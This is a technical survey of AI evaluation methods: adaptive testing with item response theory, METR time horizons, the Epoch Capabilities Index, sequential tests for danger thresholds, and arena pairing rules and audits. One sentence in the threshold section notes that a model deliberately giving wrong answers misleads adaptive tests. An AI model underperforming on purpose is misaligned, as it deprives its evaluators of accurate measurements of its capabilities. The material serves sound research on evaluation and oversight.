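Suppose a new model has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in programming, and the question bank's mathematics questions have a discrimination of 2 and its programming questions a discrimination of 1. A well-matched mathematics question then gives four times as much information as a well-matched programming question, so a test that assumes a single ability will keep selecting mathematics questions as long as the bank has some with a difficulty within 1.3 units of the ability estimate.

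After 20 questions, the test may estimate the model's ability at about 2 without having included any programming questions. That estimate implies that the model will pass 73% of programming questions of difficulty 1, but the true figure is 27%. The standard error doesn't reflect this mistake, because it is calculated on the assumption that the model has a single ability across all subjects.

Selecting questions by D-optimality for two separate abilities avoids this. For example, if both abilities start with a standard deviation of 1 and each question tests only one of them, a fifth well-matched mathematics question would increase the determinant of the information matrix by 20%. A first programming question would increase it by 25%, so the test switches to programming after four mathematics questions.

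Krumdick and colleagues tested question selection that accounts for several abilities, on a much wider range of tasks. They ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks in 27 datasets. A single factor explained almost 70% of the variation in the results, so models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. They kept a general ability that affects every question and added more specific abilities, for three in total.

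In each of 20 random splits, the researchers calibrated the test on 55 models and tried it on the other ten. They used it to predict each model's accuracy on 112 tasks that supplied none of the test's questions. The average error was just under 7 percentage points after 16 adaptively chosen questions and below 6 after 128. Some of that error is unavoidable, because the researchers measured actual accuracy on only 128 questions per task. For a model that answers half of a task's questions correctly, chance alone could produce an average error of about 3.5 points.

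Modeling several abilities instead of one made little difference when the test predicted accuracy on the same task its questions came from. With 16 questions, the error was 5.46 points with several abilities and 5.39 with one. When the test used 128 questions to predict results on other tasks, modeling several abilities lowered the error on every task, most of all on competition mathematics. Accounting for the tokens each question uses reduced the total needed for a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000.

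These results don't show how well the method would work on a stronger generation of models. Krumdick and colleagues split the models at random instead of by date, and their main analysis excluded reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. A small follow-up with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy on 16 tasks. Most of the tasks were also short and had clear answers.

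Adaptive tests can miss a new model's ability to answer the hardest questions. When all the calibration models fail a question, the system leaves it out of the fit and predicts that the next model will fail it too. This is usually right for a model of similar strength, but a new model might be the first to pass such questions, and the selection rule would have no basis for choosing them. An evaluator looking for new capabilities should therefore set aside part of the test for questions that no earlier model has passed.

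### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model has an even chance of success. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain, this is a form of item response theory with human time in place of estimated difficulty. METR's standard formula is

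log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. It then succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is 48 minutes.

Evaluators place a new task on the scale according to how long it takes people, so they can add tasks that no model has yet completed. But someone has to measure or estimate that time. Typically, about four software engineers attempt each task. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

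Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

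The margins of error are wide for strong models. In a January note, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) noted that the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and that the results depend on the shape of the fitted curve. For recent models, reasonable alternative assumptions lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

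The ceiling problem would recur with a model whose horizon is 40 hours, because every task in that suite would be shorter than that and METR would have to extend the curve beyond the data. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours on the suite are unreliable.

The strongest models of late 2026 have passed that point. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had added longer tasks, with estimated human times, in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which states that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Unless the new suite has many tasks near the models' horizons, the intervals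 are likely to be at least as wide as the one for Opus 4.5.

Uncertainty about the human times adds to this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that including it widened the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all the models in the same proportion moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

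The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, also uses item response theory. It combines many benchmarks into one score and doesn't tie the scale to an outside measure such as the time tasks take humans. The index can therefore cover more kinds of work, but a gap of two points is harder to interpret.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the following scores.

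| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra leads overall, but someone choosing a model for programming would prefer Fable 5.1. Without a margin of error for each score, it is unclear how secure either lead is.

A high position on the index doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

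### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

Safety evaluators often need to know only whether a model's ability exceeds some danger threshold. If the threshold were a time horizon of eight hours, the interval for Opus 4.5 would not settle the question, because it extends well above and below that. More tasks of around eight hours would help most, for the same reason that a licensing exam can aim its questions at the pass mark.

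A sequential test can also stop early. Evaluators might accept a model that succeeds on 20% of a set of dangerous tasks but restrict one that succeeds on 50%. The sequential probability ratio test keeps a running score, which goes up by log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 after each success and down by 0.47 after each failure. With a 5% error rate on each side, the evaluators restrict the model if the score reaches 2.94 and clear it if it reaches −2.94.

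Four successes in a row are enough to restrict the model, and seven failures in a row to clear it. If the true success rate is 20% or 50%, the test takes roughly 14 tasks on average, compared with about 24 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. The calculation assumes independent results, so several versions of one task would provide less evidence than the same number of different tasks.

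Evaluators can set different limits for the two kinds of error. If they accept a 10% chance of restricting a safe model but only a 1% chance of clearing a dangerous one, the boundaries become 2.29 and −4.50. Three successes in a row then lead to a restriction, while clearing the model takes at least ten failures.

An accurate estimate of a model's score can still lead to poor decisions when the score is near a threshold. In She and Lin's study of the data-analysis agent, the best adaptive method had an average error of 1.03 points with 200 questions. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero and release requires an 80% pass rate, a new version with a true pass rate of 79.5% would be approved about 35% of the time. She and Lin measured scores and rankings but did not test release decisions.

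Real thresholds may be hard to turn into a set of questions. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is reached when AI plausibly makes capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at the company recently sped up by a factor of about 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, using March 2024 to October 2025 as the comparison period.

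That interval includes values on both sides of the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. A policy therefore needs to state in advance what the company will do while the evidence is inconclusive. Outsiders can't easily settle this case because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

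Other threshold judgements also rely on more than test scores. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged that the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. METR also found the model substantially stronger than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on one demanding task, a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic's researchers.

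Ordinary adaptive selection is also poorly suited to finding rare, severe failures, because it favours prompts where the model has about a 50% chance of success. A model that does something seriously harmful on one prompt in 1,000 is far from that point. If a model shows no such failure on 50 randomly chosen prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 random prompts without a failure. Evaluators can find failures sooner by concentrating on suspicious prompts, but they need to know the probability of selecting each prompt to estimate how often failures occur in normal use.

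A model that deliberately gives wrong answers misleads adaptive selection, because the test lowers its estimate and moves to easier questions.

### The dispute over human test theory

Researchers disagree about how much AI evaluation should borrow from human testing. In a position paper, Zhuang and colleagues argue that AI evaluation should learn from how people are tested. Sühr and colleagues oppose evaluating AI with human tests and call for tests designed for AI. The two positions are at least partly compatible, because an evaluator can apply item response theory, a method from human testing, to questions written for AI and calibrated on AI models.

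The case for borrowing the statistical methods is strong when the aim is to use fewer questions. In their roadmap, Truong and colleagues cite an adaptive reading test for people that reached a reliability of 0.9 with 75 questions instead of 125. They also consider predicting the missing results in a partly filled table of models and questions a largely solved problem. In the production study, however, the standard Rasch method did worse than random sampling when the budget was small.

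Interpreting a model's score as if a person had earned it is harder to justify. If someone passes a medical exam, the examiner can assume they have many ordinary skills that the exam didn't test. A model with the same score may lack some of them. The flat part of METR's curve is a milder example, because tasks that take people very different amounts of time can be about equally hard for AI. The roadmap by Truong and colleagues also cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, about 22% of which didn't define what they measured, a problem that better question selection can't fix.

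Both human tests and AI benchmarks usually assume that ability stays fixed during the test. The roadmap distinguishes this static case from a dynamic one, in which the evaluator estimates how ability changes over time. Students learn from practice and feedback, while AI systems change through further training, updates or material seen earlier in the same session.

Suppose an agent keeps notes between questions and its ability rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a test of 100 questions. A single ability estimate will be near 0.5, which is too low by the end of the test. Starting each question in a fresh session keeps the ability fixed, but the result describes an agent without its notes. If users will let the agent keep notes, the evaluator also has to measure the change in ability, for example by placing questions of known difficulty at random throughout the test.

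## Replays and simulations of arena matchmaking

Researchers have mostly tested pairing rules for arenas by simulating votes or replaying votes people had already cast. The savings they report range from 5% to more than 90%, largely because they estimated different things and compared their rules with different baselines.

### The 2024 Chatbot Arena rule

Chiang and colleagues chose each pair with a probability proportional to

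√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and v is the estimated variance for that pair. The formula gives the amount by which one more vote would shrink the standard error of the pair's win rate.

The rule favours close pairs, but it favours rarely sampled pairs much more. A pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as an equally variable pair with 400. With equal vote counts, an even pair is only 1.7 times as likely to come up as a pair whose favourite wins 90% of the time. Each vote lowers a pair's priority, so the counts level out, and in the long run the even pair gets only about 23% more votes than the lopsided one. This fits the simulation by Sargent and colleagues, in which the rule spread battles almost evenly.

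To test the rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 213,576 stored votes, treated the fitted scores as true and used them to simulate new votes. The table shows how many votes each method needed.

| Target | Random pairing | 2024 rule | Extra votes with random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of each pair, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 | 4,400 | 54% |
| Scores, to a precision of 0.3 (about 52 Elo points) | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

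The rule helps much more with the win rates because each one has to be estimated separately. An arena with 50 models has 1,225 pairs, and without a statistical model of the scores, a vote on one pair gives no information about the others. Random pairing leaves some pairs with few votes, and the rule directs more votes to those pairs.

A Bradley-Terry fit already fills most of the gaps left by pairs of models that have rarely met. It estimates how far apart two such models are from their results against shared opponents, so a direct vote adds little. In estimating the scores, the rule saved 800 votes, less than a day's voting on the platform at the time.

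### Taking indirect evidence into account

A rule based on Fisher information can allow for what shared opponents have already shown. Under D-optimality, which aims for low joint uncertainty, the best next battle is the one with the largest value of

p(1 − p) × (variance of the estimated score gap)

The variance here reflects all the votes, including those from battles with other opponents. Suppose two equally strong models have met only five times, but thousands of votes from battles with shared opponents have reduced the standard error of their gap to 10 Elo points. Another pair is 200 points apart, with a standard error of 40 after 50 meetings. The D-optimal rule gives a battle between the second pair a score about 12 times as high as one between the first, while the 2024 rule would be about 30 times as likely to choose the first pair.

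*Fewer Battles, More Gain* selects pairs by A- or D-optimality and reports better efficiency and more reliable results than existing methods on simulated and real data. The saving over random pairing depends on how far apart the models are. In the earlier example of six models spaced 100 points apart, the best of the four schedules had a total variance only 4% below that of matching every pair equally, but the saving would be larger in an arena with many badly mismatched pairs.

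*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* adds a labelling budget and a minimum selection probability for every pair. The rule can also skip the vote on a given prompt. The minimum limits how far the rule can adapt. With ten models there are 45 pairs, so a 1% minimum for each fixes 45% of the selection probability in advance. With 50 models, a 1% minimum is impossible because the minimums for the 1,225 pairs would add up to more than 100%.

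### Placement matches and a rating window

A new model has no score, so a rule that pairs models with similar scores can't choose its opponents. Wang and colleagues solve this on Inclusion Arena with placement matches, which work like a binary search. The new model plays several battles against the model in the middle of the ranking. If it wins most of them, the search moves to the upper half, and otherwise to the lower half. The search stops when the new model's win rate is close to 50% or fewer than three candidates remain. With 100 ranked models, it takes at most six or seven rounds.

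Wang and colleagues used ten battles per round in their replay, few enough for luck to matter. A newcomer 100 Elo points stronger than the middle model still loses most of its ten battles 11% of the time, and the search then continues in the wrong half. The platform can recover because it keeps refitting the scores to all the votes, so a newcomer placed too low will rise as it beats its neighbours.

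After placement, the platform mainly picks opponents within the rating window described earlier, and favours models that have met each other least.

Wang and colleagues first used a Bradley-Terry model to simulate battles among 100 models with scores between 400 and 1,400, using budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 battles. Pairing models within a window of about 150 points gave the most accurate scores and ranking. In a separate calculation, pairing within a window reduced the total variance by 37% compared with random pairing at 10,000 battles, and by 32% at a million. Random pairing would need 59% more battles to match the first result and 46% more to match the second.

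The method did less well on real votes. Wang and colleagues replayed 1,093,875 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, leaving out ties. They used the first fifth to set starting scores, fed in the rest by date and refitted the scores every three simulated days. The baseline took votes in the order the platform had collected them.

Wang and colleagues' rule did not match the baseline until the window reached about 250 points. With a wide enough window, the rule reached a root-mean-square error of 3.07 Elo points using 65.67% of the votes, about 12% fewer votes than the baseline, which reached 3.00 using 75.03%. Requiring a minimum number of comparisons between the chosen models made the results worse. They attribute this to the sparse data, since the rule then had to use less informative battles to meet the requirement.

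There are several likely reasons for the smaller saving:

- The baseline was not random pairing. Chatbot Arena had itself favoured close pairs for part of this period.
- A replay can use only votes that people cast. If few of them fall inside a narrow window, the comparison graph becomes poorly connected, which is the explanation Wang and colleagues give.
- The reference scores came from all the votes, including those between distant models. If preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model, a narrow window produces different scores, and the replay counts the difference as error.

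The reference also makes the errors look small. Any rule that used every vote would have an error of zero, because the reference is fitted to those same votes. An error of 3 points is therefore relative to the stored votes, and the error relative to the true scores could be larger.

To check how well a single scale describes the votes, Wang and colleagues also fitted a model that gives each competitor two numbers and so allows cycles of preference. Votes from their own platform fit a single scale better than the Chatbot Arena votes did, which makes a rating window safer there. But 98% of their comparisons came from one of the platform's two apps, so the result may not hold for other apps.

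### Sorting the models

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues rank models without estimating scores. Their best-performing method uses quicksort, which picks one model, compares all the others with it and splits them into a stronger and a weaker group. It then repeats this within each group. Models in different groups don't need to be compared with each other, so sorting 46 models takes about 230 comparisons on average, instead of the 1,035 needed to compare every pair.

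Each comparison uses the anytime-valid test and the prompt selection described earlier.

From each of their three sets of stored preferences, the researchers kept a group of models in which every pair had some votes. They measured agreement as the share of votes won by the higher-ranked model, weighting every pair equally.

| Stored preferences | Models | Votes used | Agreement after sorting | Agreement of a Bradley-Terry fit to all votes |
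|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The losses are larger than they look, because a random order would already agree with half the votes. On the Arena votes, the full fit beat a random order by 12.6 percentage points and sorting beat it by 11.0, so sorting lost about an eighth of the gain. The second set probably needed a larger share of its votes because every pair had fewer than 100 votes, too few for many of the tests to finish early.

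Part of the reduction in votes comes from accepting more mistakes between nearly equal models. Such pairs take the most votes to settle, and putting them in the wrong order hardly changes the agreement. With the same error limit for every pair, quicksort used 15.0% of the Arena votes and reached 61.9% agreement. The version that uses fewer votes is therefore least reliable for deciding which of two close leaders is better.

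Mistakes early in the sorting are also hard to undo. If a strong model loses its first comparison by chance, it stays in the weaker group and is never compared with models of similar strength. On the Arena votes, a version with stricter error limits for the early rounds used 15.9% and reached 61.3%, both slightly worse than with the same limit throughout.

The 7% to 22% figure is relative to using every stored vote, so it doesn't show how much sorting saves over random pairing. The Arena set has about 140,000 votes on some 1,200 pairs. A random tenth of the votes would give each of the 46 models a few hundred votes and a standard error below 20 Elo points. By a rough calculation, a Bradley-Terry fit to that tenth would lose less than half a percentage point of agreement, compared with 1.6 points for sorting. The main benefit of sorting with these tests is that it limits the chance of error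 in each comparison without assuming a Bradley-Terry model.

### Looking only for the best models

Many evaluators only want to choose a model to use, so they have little reason to measure the weak ones precisely. Zouhar and colleagues tested measuring weak models less precisely by replaying 37 past translation competitions, which averaged 15 models and 570 texts each. People had scored every translation individually, giving 290,000 scores. Each replay began with every model's scores on five texts and then chose which model to score next.

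The researchers scored the rankings with a version of Kendall's tau that weights each pair of models by 1/(rank² × rank²). With 15 models, swapping the top two counts about 11,000 times as much as swapping the bottom two. Sampling models in proportion to one over their current rank scored 0.951 on average, compared with 0.924 for equal allocation. The weighted share of pairs in the wrong order was 2.5%, compared with 3.8%. A step-by-step rule that could look up all the stored scores in advance also reached 0.951, so a cleverer rule of that kind could have gained little more.

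Weak models get few evaluations under this rule. Out of 1,500 evaluations of 15 models, the leader would receive about 450 and the last model about 30, instead of 100 each. The last model's standard error would be 1.8 times as large as with equal allocation, and the leader's less than half as large. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes the overall ranking less precise, but this loss barely affects their weighted measure.

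They also tried putting the most difficult texts first. When they compared simple averages, this lowered the adaptive rule's result from 0.951 to 0.939, because the weaker models had been scored only on the hardest texts. Estimating the difficulty of each text and filling in the missing scores removed the problem. With that correction, and with texts ordered by difficulty per unit of annotation time, the adaptive rule reached 0.962 and equal allocation 0.942, so the order of the texts and the choice of models both helped.

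Computer scientists call this a best-arm problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines, or "arms", with a limited number of pulls. One standard solution, successive rejects, tests all the models equally, drops the worst, and repeats with the survivors. With six models and 600 evaluations, it drops the first model after each has answered 51 questions, and the next after the remaining five have answered 61 each in total. The last two answer about 153 each.

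If the first model dropped passes about half its questions, the standard error of its score is 7 percentage points. Its score is also likely to be too low, because an unlucky model is more likely to be dropped. The remaining models answer more questions, so their bad luck can average out. Publishing these scores as if they came from an ordinary benchmark would mislead someone considering a cheaper model from lower in the ranking.

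AI models often give similar answers, and paired comparisons can use this. Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, add such comparisons to successive rejects. Suppose model A passes 80% of questions and model B 78%. On 4% of questions only A is right, on 2% only B is right, and on the remaining 94% they do equally well. The variance of the estimated difference, times the number of questions n, is then

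- 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.060 if both models answer the same questions
- 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.332 if they answer separate random samples

Reducing the 95% margin of error to the two-point difference takes about 570 questions if both models answer the same ones, or about 3,200 per model if they answer separate samples. Lyu and colleagues prove that their method's guarantees improve as the models become more similar. Across 15 benchmarks, the method had the lowest average error rate of those they compared. It also needed the smallest budget to find the best model reliably in the worst case.

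An arena has part of this advantage, since both models in a battle answer the same prompt. But results are harder to compare across battles, because each visitor brings a new prompt. *Arena-Lite* (2024) compares models directly in tournaments instead of comparing each one with the same baseline answers. This gave more accurate rankings with fewer comparisons, in both modelling and experiments. Comparing every model with one baseline is the star schedule from the earlier calculation, in which the estimated gap between any two other models includes the errors from both models' comparisons with the baseline.

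Other methods define the best model differently. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* looks for the best few models and concentrates on those near the cutoff. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* compares models, prompts and settings. It weighs what another query is expected to reveal against the cost of that query, and signals when to stop.

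Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, search for the model that suits one particular user. Their method estimates how much the user would like each model and adds a bonus for uncertainty. If a familiar model has an estimate of 1.0 and a bonus of 0.1, and a less familiar one has 0.6 and 0.6, the second gets the next trial because 1.2 is higher than 1.1. A comparison can also change the estimates for similar models that the user hasn't tried. Because the method is built around one person's needs and budget, the model it selects may suit that user well and still rank low in a public arena.

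### Comparing the reported gains

The next table lists the main results. Each has its own target and baseline, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods.

| Study | Target | Source of the results | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Win rate of every pair | Votes drawn from a Bradley-Terry fit | Random pairing | 35% fewer votes |
| Chiang and colleagues | All scores | Votes drawn from a Bradley-Terry fit | Random pairing | 5% fewer votes |
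| Wang and colleagues | All scores | Calculation from the Bradley-Terry model | Random pairing | 32% to 37% less variance |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores from the full record | Stored votes | The platform's own pairing | About 12% fewer votes |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | An order that agrees with the votes | Stored votes | All stored votes | 78% to 93% fewer votes |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Order of the leading models | Stored human scores | Equal allocation | Weighted tau of 0.951 instead of 0.924 |

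The two results for all scores against random pairing differ mainly because the rules treat mismatches differently. The 2024 rule spreads votes almost evenly over the pairs, so it can't save many of the battles that random pairing wastes on mismatches. Wang and colleagues' rule excludes most mismatches, which are common in their simulation because the models cover a range of 1,000 Elo points. It would save far fewer battles in an arena whose models all lie within 200 points.

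The rows about scores are most useful to an evaluator who publishes scores for every model, and in those rows the more realistic replay saved about 12%. The best-arm methods are designed for someone who is choosing a single model and can accept poor estimates for the other models.

### What simulated and stored votes leave out

When votes come from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, each pair has one fixed win probability, but real win rates can vary greatly with the prompt. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations, which correspond to gaps of nearly 600 and about 20 Elo points. A pairing rule that uses only the average win rate can't take advantage of this variation.

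The mix of prompts can also change over time. Suppose those two win rates hold for coding and for everything else, and a newly released model attracts programmers. If half the prompts are about code in the first week, the stronger model wins 75% of battles, a gap of 191 points. If the share later falls to a fifth, it wins 62%, a gap of 84 points. If newcomers get most of their battles in the first week, the measured gap will be close to the larger figure. Weighting votes by how often the platform chose each pair doesn't correct this unless the weights also account for the date or the prompt.

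Replaying real votes in date order, as Wang and colleagues did, preserves some of these changes. But it assumes that people would have cast the same votes under a different pairing rule. Visitors who keep seeing two nearly identical answers might vote carelessly or leave. A developer might also update a model during the weeks it takes to collect votes under a live rule, whereas stored answers stay the same.

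Zouhar and colleagues point out a similar risk with paid annotators. As an adaptive rule removes weak models, annotators see better and better translations and may become stricter. A model that received most of its scores late would then look worse than it is. Stored scores can't show this change because annotators gave them under the old schedule. The 2026 round of the same translation competition used adaptive allocation with live annotators. Organisers of such a round could check for drift by having annotators rescore some translations from the start.

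An arena could test a new pairing rule more directly by randomly assigning visitors to it or to random pairing. It would then compare the scores from each group with a separate set of randomly paired votes from the same weeks.

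## What the records of public arenas show

Arena has changed its pairing rule several times since it opened in 2023. Researchers have used its records to check how evenly it treated different models and whether one score per model can describe how people vote.

### How the pairing rule changed

In its first week the platform had nine models and about 4,700 votes. Chiang and colleagues used a rough ranking from their own tests to favour pairings they expected to be strong. They then switched to drawing pairs uniformly to cover the whole ranking better. In their 2024 paper they proposed favouring the pairs with the most uncertain win rates.

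By spring 2025 the platform, then called LMArena, had another reason to sample models unequally. Its *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) explains that the platform showed the best and newest models more often because visitors wanted to try them and new models needed votes before their scores could stabilize.

The current rule is closer to an even draw. It typically samples models uniformly, with adjustments. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 30, 2026, gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of an adjustment. The latest version, which is undated, omits this example, so outsiders can't tell how strongly Arena still favours the leaders. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

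Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two models drawn at random. It began counting votes from these battles in May and found two biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry fit. The prompts in these battles are also longer, harder and more often about code, so including them changes the mix of prompts behind the scores.

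Reweighting cannot correct for pairs of models that were never on the platform at the same time, because they have no votes against each other to reweight. Arena therefore overstates in its policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it sets. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public log of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Only 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs among its 129 models had at least 50 votes that were not ties. For the other two thirds, the estimated gap between the two models' scores depends mostly on results against shared opponents, and is accurate only if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

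Arena introduced its current reweighting scheme in July 2025. The change widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties in the ranking. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes code that anyone can use to rerun the calculation on released votes.

*3D GameDev Arena* (2026) uses similar weights to rank coding agents from votes on the browser games they build. It publishes each agent's raw win rate beside its expected win rate against an average opponent, so readers can see how much the adjustment changed each result.

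### An audit of two million battles

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena's records from January 2024 to April 2025. They combined sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted models to the arena, and they disclose this. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open models appeared less often than proprietary ones.

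The audit found large differences in how often models appeared. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles. The highest daily rate for a single model was 22% at xAI, 17.9% at Meta and 3.3% at Reka, a small startup. If models were drawn uniformly from a pool of 38, about the number of public models still active at the end of the audit, each would appear in about 5% of battles.

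Singh and colleagues measured these rates on about 5,800 battles that they collected from January to March 2025, or roughly 65 a day if they collected them evenly. With so few battles a day, a model with a 10% chance of appearing in each battle would probably have reached about 20% on its busiest day. The maximum rates therefore overstate how often these models usually appeared, although chance alone can't explain a tenfold difference.

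Over the whole period, OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%, but the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about definitions.

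More battles also give a developer more prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues trained one model on three mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the arena. The model won 23.5% of comparisons with a fixed opponent when the mixture had no arena data, and 49.9% when 70% of the data came from the arena. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that an AI judge decided these comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train for this kind of prompt, but it doesn't measure how many points the model would gain when humans vote.

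### Retired models and changing prompts

The platform officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. The two counts must overlap, since they add up to more than the total of 243 models. About 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary models were no longer active.

A retired model keeps its old results, so its score reflects the prompts that people typed while it was active. The mix of prompts has changed over time. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while the share in Chinese rose to 16.4% in March 2024 and fell to 6.2% by January 2025.

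Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four models and two kinds of task. Most early battles used the first task, and most later ones used the second. When model D left halfway through, models A and D finished lower in the final ranking than they did when all four stayed, and B and C finished higher.

In the simulation, for example, B beats D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Suppose that each half of the battles draws 80% of its prompts from its main task. B then wins 76% of its battles against D in the first half and 34% in the second, or 55% overall. If D retires at the halfway point, the record includes only their first-half battles. The measured gap is then 200 Elo points in B's favour instead of 35, although D would win most of their battles on the current prompts.

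The simulation treats the complete record as the truth, but someone picking a model today may care only about today's prompts, and for them even the complete record is misleading. Arena acknowledges this trade-off in a post on its scoring methods. Its current score is fitted to all the votes at once, so it settles on a stable value but doesn't adapt when the mix of votes changes. A score updated vote by vote, such as Elo, does adapt, but it keeps fluctuating.

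Retiring models can also make the comparison graph sparser. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues ran 2,000 battles among seven models. The ranking was correct when every pair could meet, but the bottom four models were in the wrong order when only some pairs could. The real graph was much denser in the log that Bakshi and colleagues used. On average, a model in that log had at least 50 decisive votes against each of 41 opponents. On that evidence, changing prompts threatened the scores more than a disconnected graph did, at least until August 2024.

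### Publishing the best of several variants

Developers can test unreleased models on the platform under anonymous names and see the results privately. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They identified the developers by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong. Meta had another 16 variants on the platform's separate leaderboard for images.

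If a developer tests several variants and publishes only the highest score, luck will inflate that score even when the variants are identical. Each score is the true value plus a random error, and the highest score probably has a large positive error. The next table gives the average inflation in Elo points, assuming evenly matched opponents and no ties.

| Identical variants tested | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
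|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Arena's estimate is close to this, at about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from their simulation, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They give about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, although testing more variants should raise the maximum. Arena objected that the gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

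Real variants differ in quality, so the gain from publishing only the highest-scoring one is not all luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 30 points and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The highest score will be about 64 points above the average variant, with about 56 of those points coming from choosing a better model and only 8 from luck. The published score is therefore fairly accurate for that model, but the developer has had 27 chances to find a variant that suits the arena's visitors, while a competitor with one submission has had only one.

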